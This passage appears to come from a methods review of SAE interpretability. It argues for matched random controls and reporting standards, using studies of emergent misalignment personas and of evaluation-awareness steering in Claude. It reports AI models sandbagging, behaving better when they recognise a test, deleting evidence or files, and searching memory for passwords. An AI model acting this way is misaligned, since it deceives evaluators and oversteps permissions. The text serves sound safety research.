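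Some behaviours are also easier to disrupt than others. To refuse a harmful request, a model has to notice the harm and act on it, and a steering vector that interferes with either step could turn a refusal into compliance. Making a model volunteer a plan to enslave humanity probably takes a more specific vector. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, seems easy to disrupt. According to *Can SAE Steering Reveal Sandbagging?*, earlier researchers recovered the abilities of a model told to sandbag just by adding noise to its weights or activations. If steering with an evaluation-awareness feature also recovers them, the feature's meaning may be irrelevant. One commenter on the post asked how often a random vector at the same layer would recover the right answers on the same questions. Without that number, the result is hard to interpret.

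### Matched controls

The null model for an intervention is the same operation applied to something unrelated to the claim. Researchers can match it to the real intervention in several ways:

| Control | Explanation it rules out if the real feature has a larger effect |
|---|---|
| Isotropic random vector of equal length | Any push of this size would do |
| Covariance-matched random vector of equal length | Any push along directions the model uses would do |
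| Random SAE features, scaled to equal length | Any learned feature would do |
| Random features with similar activity | Ablating any equally active feature would do |
| Random features from the same shortlist | The search found the effect, and reading the dashboards added nothing |
| Shuffled matches between two sets of features | Any pair of features would agree this well |

A random control for steering only needs to have the same length as the feature's vector, but a control for ablation also needs to be similarly active. The typical size of the change from an ablation is the root mean square of the feature's activation *f*(**x**), so ablating a feature that rarely fires is a very weak control for ablating one that fires constantly.

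Researchers usually try several steering strengths and report the best result, so they need to do the same for the random vectors. Otherwise the real feature has more chances than the random vectors to produce a large effect.

Steering and ablation experiments also need enough random vectors. Sampling thousands of answers with one random vector measures that vector's effect precisely, but doesn't show how much the effect varies between vectors. The lowest possible p-value under the (1 + *b*)/(*B* + 1) formula is 0.5 with one random vector and about 0.09 with ten.

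### Persona features in GPT-4o

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. This effect is known as emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for its cause with an SAE that has 2.1 million features. They narrowed these down in three steps:

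1. They fine-tuned nine models on insecure code or obviously bad advice, and kept the 1,000 features whose average activation on 44 test prompts rose most.
2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features, at 0.4 times the typical size of the internal state, and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment.
3. For each of the 40, they tried 15 strengths and used the highest one at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. They then studied the ten features with the strongest effects.

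The strongest was feature 10, the "toxic persona". It fires on quotes from morally questionable characters and on role-play jailbreaks (prompts that ask the model to play a character to get around its safety training). Its top tokens include "killing", "attackers", "executions" and "assault". Feature 89, "sarcastic advice", is also among the four strongest, but its list of top tokens begins with "align", "Spe", "preferably", "mission" and "compose". A reader who skipped features with incoherent token lists would have missed it.

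Wang and colleagues conclude that the model learns misaligned personas in its original training and that fine-tuning on bad advice amplifies them. Steering against the ten features reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models, which supports this. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas a feature for sarcasm and satire did cause factual errors. General damage to the model wouldn't easily explain that difference.

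Neither the account of the search nor the appendix on steering describes a comparison with random vectors. The 1,000 features in step 2 could have provided a similar comparison, because they were all steered at the same strength. A histogram of their effects would show whether feature 10 is far from the rest or at the top of a smooth range. The search and the final scores also used the same 44 prompts, so the scores of the ten selected features are probably somewhat too high.

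### Random features from the same shortlist

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) ran a similar search on four open models and included a random baseline. Their SAEs have about 131,000 features, or 262,000 for Gemma 3. They fine-tuned each model on harmful medical, legal or security advice, and separately on good advice from the same field. For each field, they listed the 200 features most elevated in the harmful version compared with the good one. They read the features' explanations and chose 25 to 39 features per model that seemed relevant, such as those about jailbreaks, manipulation or sarcasm.

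For the baseline, they steered each model with 50 random features from the same shortlist. This is a direct test of reading dashboards, because both groups of features had risen during harmful fine-tuning but differed in their explanations.

| Model | Features chosen | Of these, induced misalignment | Average rate, chosen | Average rate, random | Highest rate, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | not given | not given | 62.1% |
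| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 4.63% | 0.06% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 2.22% | 0.06% | 24.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 3.28% | 0.20% | 16.3% |

Each rate is the share of misaligned answers at a feature's best strength, with at most 10% of answers incoherent. If Vetter and colleagues scored each random feature on 240 answers, as in their standard evaluation, 0.06% is about seven misaligned answers out of 12,000. They tested some extra strengths for promising features, which favours the chosen group but could hardly explain such a large gap.

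A permutation test found that the chosen features had a rate 3.27 percentage points higher on average, with p < 0.001. This is exactly the average difference across Gemma 2, Llama and Qwen, so the test seems to have left out Gemma 3. That leaves no published baseline for the paper's most striking result, in which a single feature made Gemma 3 give misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with only 35% for harmful fine-tuning. Random features are unlikely to come anywhere near 62%, given the results for the other three models.

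Choosing features whose explanations sounded relevant clearly helped, but only 25 of the 126 chosen features, about one in five, induced misalignment. How much a feature had risen during fine-tuning didn't predict its steering effect at all.

Vetter and colleagues also tested whether the text that activates these features can cause misalignment. They ranked a million web documents by a feature's average activation, had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 questions and answers inspired by documents near the top, and fine-tuned a model on them. Gemma 3 then gave 10.4% misaligned answers, compared with 4.0% when the questions and answers were inspired by random documents, so part of the effect came from the procedure. For Gemma 2, the rates were 6.3% and 3.8%. Vetter and colleagues' conclusion that the documents' content contributes the larger share of the effect holds for Gemma 3, but for Gemma 2 the random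 documents produced 60% as much misalignment as the selected ones.

### Evaluation awareness in Claude

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. In Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, researchers tried to measure how much of the model's good behaviour depended on this. They used 14 vectors:

- Four were SAE features that became more active on safety tests over the course of training, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". People had rewritten all four labels by hand. The lists of features that rose most also included many that seem irrelevant, such as "colons after JSON field names".
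- Six were SAE features that researchers found by less systematic methods, such as looking at what was active when the model said it was being tested.
- Four were differences between the model's internal states on paired prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

One feature in the card has the number 885177, so the search covered at least 885,000 features.

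The main test used 100 invented scenarios in which Claude could gain by misbehaving, for example by deleting evidence. Without steering, Claude said more than 80% of the time that it seemed to be in a test, and it never misbehaved. Steering against any of the 14 vectors made it mention testing less often. Steering against some of them also made it misbehave, in up to 8–9% of scenarios.

As a control, the researchers steered with ten random SAE features of the same length as the chosen vectors. The random features caused no misbehaviour, but they made the model mention testing somewhat less often. Steering in any direction may therefore account for part of the drop in mentions of testing seen with the chosen vectors. The increase in misbehaviour is better evidence that the chosen vectors matter.

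The random features produced no misbehaviour in about 1,000 scenarios, so their average rate is below about 0.3%. Each was tested in only 100 scenarios, however, so any one of them could have a true rate of up to 3%. A chosen vector with a rate of 1% or 2% is therefore hard to distinguish from a random one, while 8–9% is clearly above the random average. The control is also a better match for the SAE features than for the vectors from paired prompts, whose lengths were not standardised.

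The effect depended heavily on the test. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, misbehaviour rose from zero to one or a few cases, and in scenarios about financial crimes it stayed at zero. In longer automated audits, the strongest vectors had significantly larger effects than random SAE features. Anthropic concluded that Claude's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests. Even with the most effective steering, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less often than the earlier Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the main scenarios.

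Random features can't rule out the possibility that a vector combines evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour, in which case steering against it might remove both. Anthropic considers this less likely because neither the features' activation examples nor the paired prompts are about right and wrong.

Anthropic repeated the experiment without SAE features on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. It made three vectors from paired prompts about being tested, being monitored and behaving differently when observed. The controls also came from paired sentences, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". These controls are a better match than random directions because the same procedure produced both kinds of vector. Steering against the three vectors moderately increased misbehaviour, mostly by making the model more willing to help with misuse.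 The controls had smaller or non-significant effects.

The issue hasn't gone away. Anthropic reports that the later Mythos 5 still shows significant evaluation awareness and doesn't always mention it.

### Steering that works in both directions

The Mythos Preview card also has steering results with less thorough controls. Anthropic tested what it calls a large panel of emotion vectors, persona vectors and SAE features, chosen for their interpretations, to see which affected destructive actions such as deleting files without permission. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" increased these actions, while steering towards "frustration" or "cautious" reduced them. The account gives neither the number of vectors tested nor a random baseline, so readers can't tell how many effects to expect by chance. The model's activations just before real destructive actions showed the same pattern, which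 is useful separate evidence.

The direction of an effect isn't always enough to tell whether steering did more than disrupt the model. In one session, the model had searched a computer's memory for passwords it wasn't supposed to have. Steering towards an SAE feature from the card, labelled "unsafe and risky code", reduced this behaviour, but so did steering away from it. Merely disrupting the model would also reduce it.

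Steering towards the feature made the model call the task unsafe and refuse, while steering away made it do the task by ordinary means. Anthropic treats this difference as evidence that steering did not simply disrupt the model, and suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and the idea that it is bad. Steering with random vectors at the same range of strengths would show how much of the reduction needs this explanation.

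Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, points out that the card's two main sets of tools, emotion vectors and SAE features, are not reported together on the episodes that matter most for alignment. Readers therefore can't check whether the two sets support the same account.

### Random controls that are too easy to beat

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, started from prompts instead of SAE features, but the experiments show why random controls matter. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B the same text twice, describing the speaker as reckless the first time and careful the second, and found a small set of directions that captured the difference. Projecting out these directions throughout harmful fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while projecting out the same number of random directions left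 it at 27.5%.

The random control is weak, so the contrast is less decisive than it looks. The control used a single random subspace, so its confidence interval covers variation between prompts but not between subspaces. It also removed very little of the model's internal state, which has 5,120 dimensions. Eight random directions would contain on average only 0.16% of the state's squared length, whereas the persona directions may contain far more. Nadaf acknowledges both limitations. Directions for writing style or topic, which Nadaf extracted in the same way, would be a harder comparison.

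The projection also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was trained on, and a measure of that behaviour fell from 0.90 to zero. The projection may therefore have kept the training from working, rather than keeping the bad advice from spreading to other topics.

In another experiment, Nadaf measured how far the first step of fine-tuning pushes the model towards misaligned answers. For insecure code, the cosine between the fine-tuning step and the misaligned direction was 0.0192, thousands of times larger than the 0.0000029 for a random direction. But for harmless chat it was even higher, at 0.0233. Almost any real training text would beat the random direction, so beating it isn't evidence of anything specific to insecure code. Nadaf instead relied on comparing the same code presented as ordinary code and as material for a security course, and found a small but consistent difference.

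Random directions had a clear effect in a third experiment. Preventing fine-tuning from changing the weights along persona-related directions lowered a measure of misalignment by 0.541, and doing the same for random directions lowered it by 0.149. About a quarter of the effect therefore came from restricting the weights at all.

### Ablations across SAE seeds

An intervention can also give a result that depends on one particular SAE. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two models that process images. Li trained five SAEs from different random starts in each of three settings, and paired each feature with the one in another SAE whose direction matched best, using each feature only once. The test then ablates a feature and its match separately. If **δ** and **δ**′ are the resulting changes in the model's output, the error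 is

ε = Σ |**δ**′ − **δ**|² / Σ |**δ**|²

summed over a set of images. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25. If ablating the match did nothing, ε would be 1, and if it had an unrelated effect of the same size, ε would be about 2.

For the control, Li kept the same trained features but shuffled the matches:

| Setting | Real matches that passed | Shuffled matches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 54 of 512 (11%) | 0 of 1,536 |
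| SigLIP, layer 11 | 230 of 512 (45%) | 0 of 1,536 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, smaller SAE | 356 of 512 (70%) | 0 of 1,536 |

None of the 4,608 shuffled pairs passed. Li added this control after seeing the main results, but a control planned in advance gave the same result. In each setting, none of 3,200 matches with features from a frozen random decoder passed. Li also checked that the test could recognise features that were the same. All 640 pairs passed when the second SAE was a rescaled copy of the first, and none passed when the copy kept its decoder directions but fired at different times.

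This control gave a clean result partly because the test is strict, and two unrelated ablations would almost never change the output in the same way. The control shows that passing the test is meaningful, but not that the test can distinguish between very similar features. Pairing each feature with its second-best match would be a harder control.

The failures may matter more for alignment findings, most of which use a single SAE. Between 30% and 89% of the real matches failed, some despite having similar directions. In layer 6 of DINOv2, 512 of the 2,560 pairs in the full test had encoder and decoder cosines both above 0.7, and 41% of those 512 failed. If SAEs on language models behave similarly, a feature that controls misalignment in one SAE may have no equivalent in another.

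Running this test for every pair takes a lot of compute. A shortcut is to compare what the two features add to the internal state at the layer where they are ablated. This comparison predicted the test result correctly for about 99% of pairs.

### Do interpretable features steer better?

Researchers often choose which features to steer by how clear their explanations are. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs with better auto-interpretability scores are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity.

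For each SAE, they steered with 100 features on ten instructions. They chose the steering strength on five of the instructions and measured the result on the other five, so a strength that happened to work well on the first five wouldn't inflate the score. A language model gave each output three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the feature's concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero. A random direction that leaves the text fluent but doesn't introduce the concept therefore scores zero.

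They then compared every pair of SAEs. Apart from ties, Kendall's rank correlation is

τ = (pairs ranked the same way by both scores − pairs ranked in opposite ways) / all pairs

Across the 4,005 pairs, τ was 0.298, which means the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65% of them. Shuffling the steering scores gave p = 0.0002, so the relationship is very unlikely to be due to chance.

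Sparsity may explain some of it. Among SAEs with about the same number of active features per token, the average correlation was only 0.17, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.36. The correlation was 0.54 for the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active features per token, and −0.22 for those with about 520.

Wang, Hu and colleagues then chose features by how much amplifying each one changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This improved steering scores by 53% over the best existing selection method. Among the selected features, the correlation between interpretability and steering scores fell to about zero. They conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the most effective steering features. However, selecting only features with large effects may leave less variation in steering scores for interpretability to predict, which could explain part of the drop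 in correlation.

The correlations compare whole SAEs, so they don't show whether the clearest features within one SAE steer best. Vetter and colleagues' baseline comes closer to testing this. In it, features explained as being about jailbreaks or manipulation were better candidates for inducing misalignment. This shows that the content of an explanation helped, but not whether a high explanation score would.

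## Proposed reporting standards and the objections to them

Researchers currently decide for themselves what to report. Vetter and colleagues compared their misalignment features with random ones in three of four models, while Wang and colleagues described no such comparison for GPT-4o. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still lists standard evaluation protocols and reporting practices among the field's needs, though several groups have proposed some.

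### What researchers have proposed

The broadest proposal is the workflow in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which has six steps:

1. State the target: the behaviour, the inputs, the kinds of explanation allowed and the measure of error.
2. Report the residual error, which is how badly the best explanation still fits.
3. Work out whether the evidence supports only one explanation. If several fit, report all of them.
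4. Give the uncertainty, for example by repeating the analysis with other seeds, data or settings.
5. Compare the result with explicit null models.
6. State the scope of the claim, including whether it is descriptive or causal and which alternatives remain open.

The paper puts these steps in formal notation, but its proposal doesn't require other researchers to use the notation as long as they can answer the questions. The second step is easy to forget when reading dashboards. The "academic writing" label, for example, beat chance easily but was wrong for most of the passages that activate the feature.

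Heap and colleagues argue for routine baselines from randomised models and for measures of how abstract a feature is. Korznikov and colleagues offer a protocol for anyone who introduces a new SAE design and cites standard metrics as evidence that it learns meaningful features. That person would train all three frozen baselines on the same data, score them on the same metrics and use several seeds where feasible. They also advise reading the gap on each metric separately instead of giving a single pass or fail, since the gap can differ between metrics. In their own results, the soft-frozen decoder matched the trained SAE on editing but not on probing.

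Both of those proposals evaluate a whole SAE, whereas *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* proposes a plan for individual dashboards. Bloom and Lin would test every feature against a long list of token sets, estimate the false discovery rate, and show the significant sets beside the dashboard. They also suggest giving the results to the model that writes the explanations, but then an explanation's agreement with the token sets would no longer be independent evidence.

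Other proposals are about how the field should set standards. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a public platform where researchers post replications, criticisms and negative results, and gradually turn them into guidelines. Its first examples include null baselines, random samples in place of hand-picked cases, and interventions. One precedent it cites is MIAME, a 2001 genomics standard that set out the minimum information researchers must report about experiments measuring gene activity.

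Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, would require authors to say whether a claim is causal, what strategy and assumptions support it, how they tested at least one assumption, and how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed. They report that none of 30 papers had a section on such assumptions. This is weak evidence because the coders read only abstracts and basic details, where such a section could hardly appear. A smaller audit of ten papers searched the main texts and also found no dedicated section, although six of the papers discussed their assumptions in part.

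### What the proposals would cost

| Proposal | What a researcher has to run | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rotations and shuffled labels | The same analysis on altered data | One pass through the model, or less, per draw |
| Randomised models | One SAE per layer and random version, trained on 100 million tokens | 2.4 GPU-hours per SAE, plus scoring |
| Frozen SAE baselines | Three extra SAEs, trained on 500 million tokens | 36 GPU-hours, or 108 with three seeds |
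| Token sets beside dashboards | 1,000 sets against 24,576 features | Seconds of computing, plus making the sets |

The GPU figures assume the speed that Korznikov and colleagues report for Gemma-2-2B, and larger models would take longer.

The figure for token sets assumes that the researcher compares the average logit weight inside and outside each set, which takes one matrix multiplication with about 19 billion steps. The enrichment score would need random draws, and 10,000 draws are too few if each set has its own null distribution. With 24.6 million tests, the smallest possible p-value of 1/10,001 passes Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% only if about 49,000 tests reach it, or about two per feature. Standardising the scores and pooling the draws across sets, as gene set enrichment does for its false discovery rate, avoids this problem.

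Whoever releases the SAE has to do most of this work only once, and everyone who reads its dashboards benefits. Repeating the training many times takes more compute. Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, trained each version of their SAE 13 times, because 13 is the smallest number at which a permutation test between two versions can reach five standard deviations. This was feasible because they used a one-layer model and only 2,048 features. At 12 GPU-hours per SAE, one such comparison would take 312 GPU-hours. Most studies don't need such a strict test, and four runs per version are enough to reach p < 0.05.

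### A checklist for one dashboard claim

For a claim about a single dashboard, these proposals can be summarized as six items. The last column applies them to the claim that feature 6649 promotes statistical terms.

| Item | What to report | Can public data fill it for feature 6649? |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Features, tokens and themes considered | Partly. The SAE has 24,576 features and the vocabulary 50,257 tokens, but the number of pages and themes considered is unknown |
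| Null model | What was randomised, and how many draws | Yes, by calculation from the public weights |
| Correction | Method and threshold | Yes, once the search is known. For a single token, 4.75 standard deviations for one page or 6.5 for the whole SAE |
| Effect size | Logit weights, and their product with typical activations | Yes. Neuronpedia lists the top weights, and running the model gives the activations |
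| Held-out check | Result on text or tokens that didn't suggest the theme | Yes, but someone has to run it |
| Intervention | Effect of steering or ablation, compared with matched random controls | Yes, but someone has to run it |

The search history is the only item nobody else can reconstruct. Bloom and Lin chose feature 6649 as a typical example, so they probably didn't search for an unusually coherent one. But the statistics theme came from reading the top tokens. A fair test could take terms from the index of a statistics textbook, leave out the top ten tokens and their variants, and check whether the feature promotes the rest. The random directions would have to go through the same steps, including naming a theme.

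The correction also has to match the claim. On Neuronpedia, the top ten tokens for feature 15965 in the same SAE are all two-digit numbers, with weights from 0.73 to 0.80. The most negative weight is −0.75. By the rough estimate used earlier for feature 15929, the top token is only about 4.5 standard deviations above zero, so none of the ten passes the threshold for a single page. But tokens made of digits are only 3.4% of the vocabulary, so ten out of ten would be almost impossible if tokens were independent. A claim about numbers as a group needs a test of the group, and the test should compare the feature with random directions to account for the similarity between number tokens.

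That page also shows an average score of 91 for one of the feature's explanations and has a button for steering. It doesn't show what score a random explanation would get, or what effect steering with a random vector would have.

For GPT-2 small, the held-out check only requires running a small model on more text, although Enkhbayar describes validation on other data sets as expensive and often infeasible.

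Reporting standards should list intervention as a separate item because a feature's rank in a search doesn't determine its effect. When Gemma-2-9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak", ablating the feature that Guo and colleagues' search ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They picked this example after seeing the results, but their broader comparison also supports the point. For ablations that had any effect, a gradient calculation predicted the direction correctly in 91–97% of cases, and a linear probe did so in 17–35%. The gradient takes one backward pass per prompt, so a first estimate of the effect requires little compute.

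Researchers who watch an intervention's results arrive and stop when they look clear can't rely on an ordinary 95% confidence interval, which is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses confidence sequences, which remain valid whenever the researcher stops. In the paper's experiments, versions that adapt to the variance of the data made this method 10 to 30 times more efficient.

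### Exploration, better methods and usefulness

Many researchers use dashboards to get ideas, and Bloom and Lin thought p-values inappropriate at that stage. They also saw little point in working hard for very significant results, because their case studies had turned up other problems, such as overlapping token sets. Their objection is reasonable, since no p-value would have shown that "gender" was a better label than "boys' names" for feature 2896. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also exempts work meant only to generate hypotheses.

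Exploratory findings cause trouble when someone later cites them as established. Labelling them as exploratory prevents this and has no downside. Baker and Li registered their metrics and main comparisons in advance, and marked as exploratory any comparisons they designed after seeing earlier results. Rough error rates are also useful during exploration, because a researcher with ten promising features will spend the next month differently if they know that seven are probably due to chance.

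Another view is that these failures come from particular methods, and that better methods will remove them. The crosscoder results support this, since changing the training method removed nearly all the false "chat-only" features. But Minder and colleagues needed a statistical check to find those features and to show that the new method was better. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly replies that many of the proposed fixes are themselves statistical remedies, such as random baselines, introduced one case at a time.

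Even a better method needs testing under realistic conditions. In the synthetic experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, the TopK design recovered 99.9% of the true features when all were equally common, but 43% when some were much rarer than others, as in real text.

Pragmatists argue that an explanation should be judged by whether it helps with a task. If the only goal is a more accurate classifier, accuracy on new data is enough, and nobody has to explain the features. But tests of usefulness also need a baseline. If random vectors recover a sandbagging model's abilities as often as an "evaluation awareness" feature does, the steering is useful but the label doesn't explain why. Lan and colleagues add that researchers still have to define good steering and check that their benchmark represents the situations in which people will use the model.

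A checklist can also become a formality. Lan and colleagues warn that passing one may give a false sense of rigour, and Lin and Liu want reviewers to distinguish real tests of assumptions from boilerplate. Brain imaging shows that this worry is justified, since many studies used a faulty cluster correction and could still have ticked a box marked "corrected for multiple tests".

### Tiny effects in large samples

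With enough text, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. Suppose a researcher splits 122 million tokens into two equal groups and compares a feature's average activation on them. If the tokens were independent, a difference of 0.0004 standard deviations would give p < 0.05. Correcting for all 24,576 features would raise this threshold only to about 0.0009. Corrections for multiple tests guard against false positives, but they don't screen out real differences that are far too small to matter.

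Reporting effect sizes solves most of the problem, provided that the unit is meaningful. Baker and Li compare two SAE versions that explain 82.8% and 84.6% of the variance. The difference is 1.8 percentage points, but Cohen's *d* is 16.5, on a scale where 0.8 usually counts as large, because training runs with different seeds varied by only about 0.1 points. Baker and Li therefore give the raw difference where it matters.

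A researcher can also build the smallest interesting effect into the test. If δ is that effect, the null hypothesis becomes

| true difference | ≤ δ

and the researcher rejects it only if the whole confidence interval lies beyond δ. For a token, δ might be a logit change of 0.1, which multiplies the token's odds by about 1.1. More text then makes the test more precise without making trivial effects significant. Logit weights themselves don't have this problem, because they don't depend on how much text the researcher uses.

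### Rare but dangerous features

The most serious objection for AI safety is that strict thresholds miss real effects. Overlooking a feature for deception could be far worse than a false alarm, which may waste a few minutes of someone's time.

Suppose that 10 of 24,576 features are dangerous, and that each is more active on deceptive passages than on honest ones by 0.57 standard deviations. With 100 passages of each kind, this puts the average dangerous feature four standard errors above zero. The results for different one-sided thresholds are:

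| p-value threshold | False alarms | Dangerous features missed | Extra false alarms per extra dangerous feature found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000002 (Bonferroni) | 0.05 | 7.3 | – |
| 0.0001 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 0.7 |
| 0.001 | 25 | 1.8 | 11 |
| 0.01 | 246 | 0.5 | 165 |
| 0.05 | 1,228 | 0.1 | 2,600 |

Bonferroni is clearly a poor choice for finding these features. Relaxing the threshold to 0.0001 finds 3.4 more of them at a cost of 2.4 false alarms. Going from 0.001 to 0.01 is worthwhile only if missing a dangerous feature is at least 165 times as costly as checking a harmless one. At five minutes per check, 165 false alarms would take about 14 hours, which seems a small price if the danger is serious. In general, a researcher should flag a feature if

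P(dangerous | data) × cost of a miss > P(harmless | data) × cost of a false alarm

The right threshold therefore depends on how the results will be used. A list of features for someone to inspect can be long and contain mostly false alarms, but a paper that names one feature as the cause of a model's deception needs much stronger evidence.

If the model had one dangerous feature instead of ten, a search with the Bonferroni threshold would miss it 73% of the time. An audit that finds nothing should therefore report how large an effect it could have detected. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns that unstable results reported without their uncertainty can also give unjustified confidence in a model's safety.

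A looser threshold may not help with features that rarely fire. Suppose a feature fires on 2% of deceptive passages and never on honest ones. With 100 passages of each kind, it will fire about twice, and if it were unrelated to deception, both firings would still be in deceptive passages about a quarter of the time. With 500 of each, it will fire about ten times, for a p-value of about 0.001. With 950, it will fire about 19 times, which is enough to pass a Bonferroni correction for the whole SAE. That is only about twice the text needed to reach 0.001 without a correction. For such features, collecting more deceptive passages is a much better remedy than lowering the standard.

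### When several explanations fit equally well

No threshold helps if two incompatible explanations make the same predictions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this non-identifiability and considers it a deeper problem than chance findings. The paper illustrates it with a tiny model. The input *X* is 0 or 1, two internal components *A* and *B* each copy it, and the output is

*Y* = *A* or *B*

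so *Y* is 1 if either component is 1. To test whether *A* explains the output, a researcher sets *B* to 0 and checks whether the model still works. It does, for every input. The same test also succeeds for *B*. "The model uses *A*" and "the model uses *B*" both fit perfectly, and so does "the model uses both".

The researcher can test every possible input here, so there is no sampling error and correcting for multiple tests changes nothing. Both single-component explanations would beat a random baseline. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either, because *A* alone and *B* alone are equally simple.

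What does help is a different experiment. The researcher sets one component to 1 while the input is 0, and compares the model's output with what each explanation predicts:

| | Ordinary inputs | *X* = 0, *A* set to 1 | *X* = 0, *B* set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual output | Same as *X* | 1 | 1 |
| Only *A* matters | Same as *X* | 1 | 0 (wrong) |
| Only *B* matters | Same as *X* | 0 (wrong) | 1 |
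| Both matter | Same as *X* | 1 | 1 |

These experiments rule out every explanation but the last. Before them, researchers could have reported only that either component is sufficient and that the evidence didn't distinguish between the explanations.

Ablation can also mislead in the other direction. Removing *A* alone changes nothing, because *B* still produces the same result, so a researcher might conclude that *A* plays no part. Similar compensation, called the hydra effect, occurs in real language models. If ablating a suspected deception feature has no effect, another feature may have compensated for its removal.

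One could object that a network runs one particular algorithm, whether or not researchers can identify it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that recovering that algorithm still requires evidence that distinguishes it from the alternatives. In the toy model, the experiments that would provide this evidence are obvious. In a large network, backup pathways may operate only in some contexts, and finding the right experiments is an open problem. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same neural network mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right.

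SAEs raise the same question about the features themselves. Lin and Liu cite a 2025 study by Leask and colleagues, which found that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. Features from the larger SAE could also break down into combinations of features from the smaller one. So another SAE might divide what feature 6649 does between one feature for correlation and another for significance tests. All three features could steer the model as their labels predict and have top tokens that beat every random baseline. Lin and Liu point out that successful steering shows that a feature affects behaviour, but not that its SAE has divided the model's internal state in the right way.
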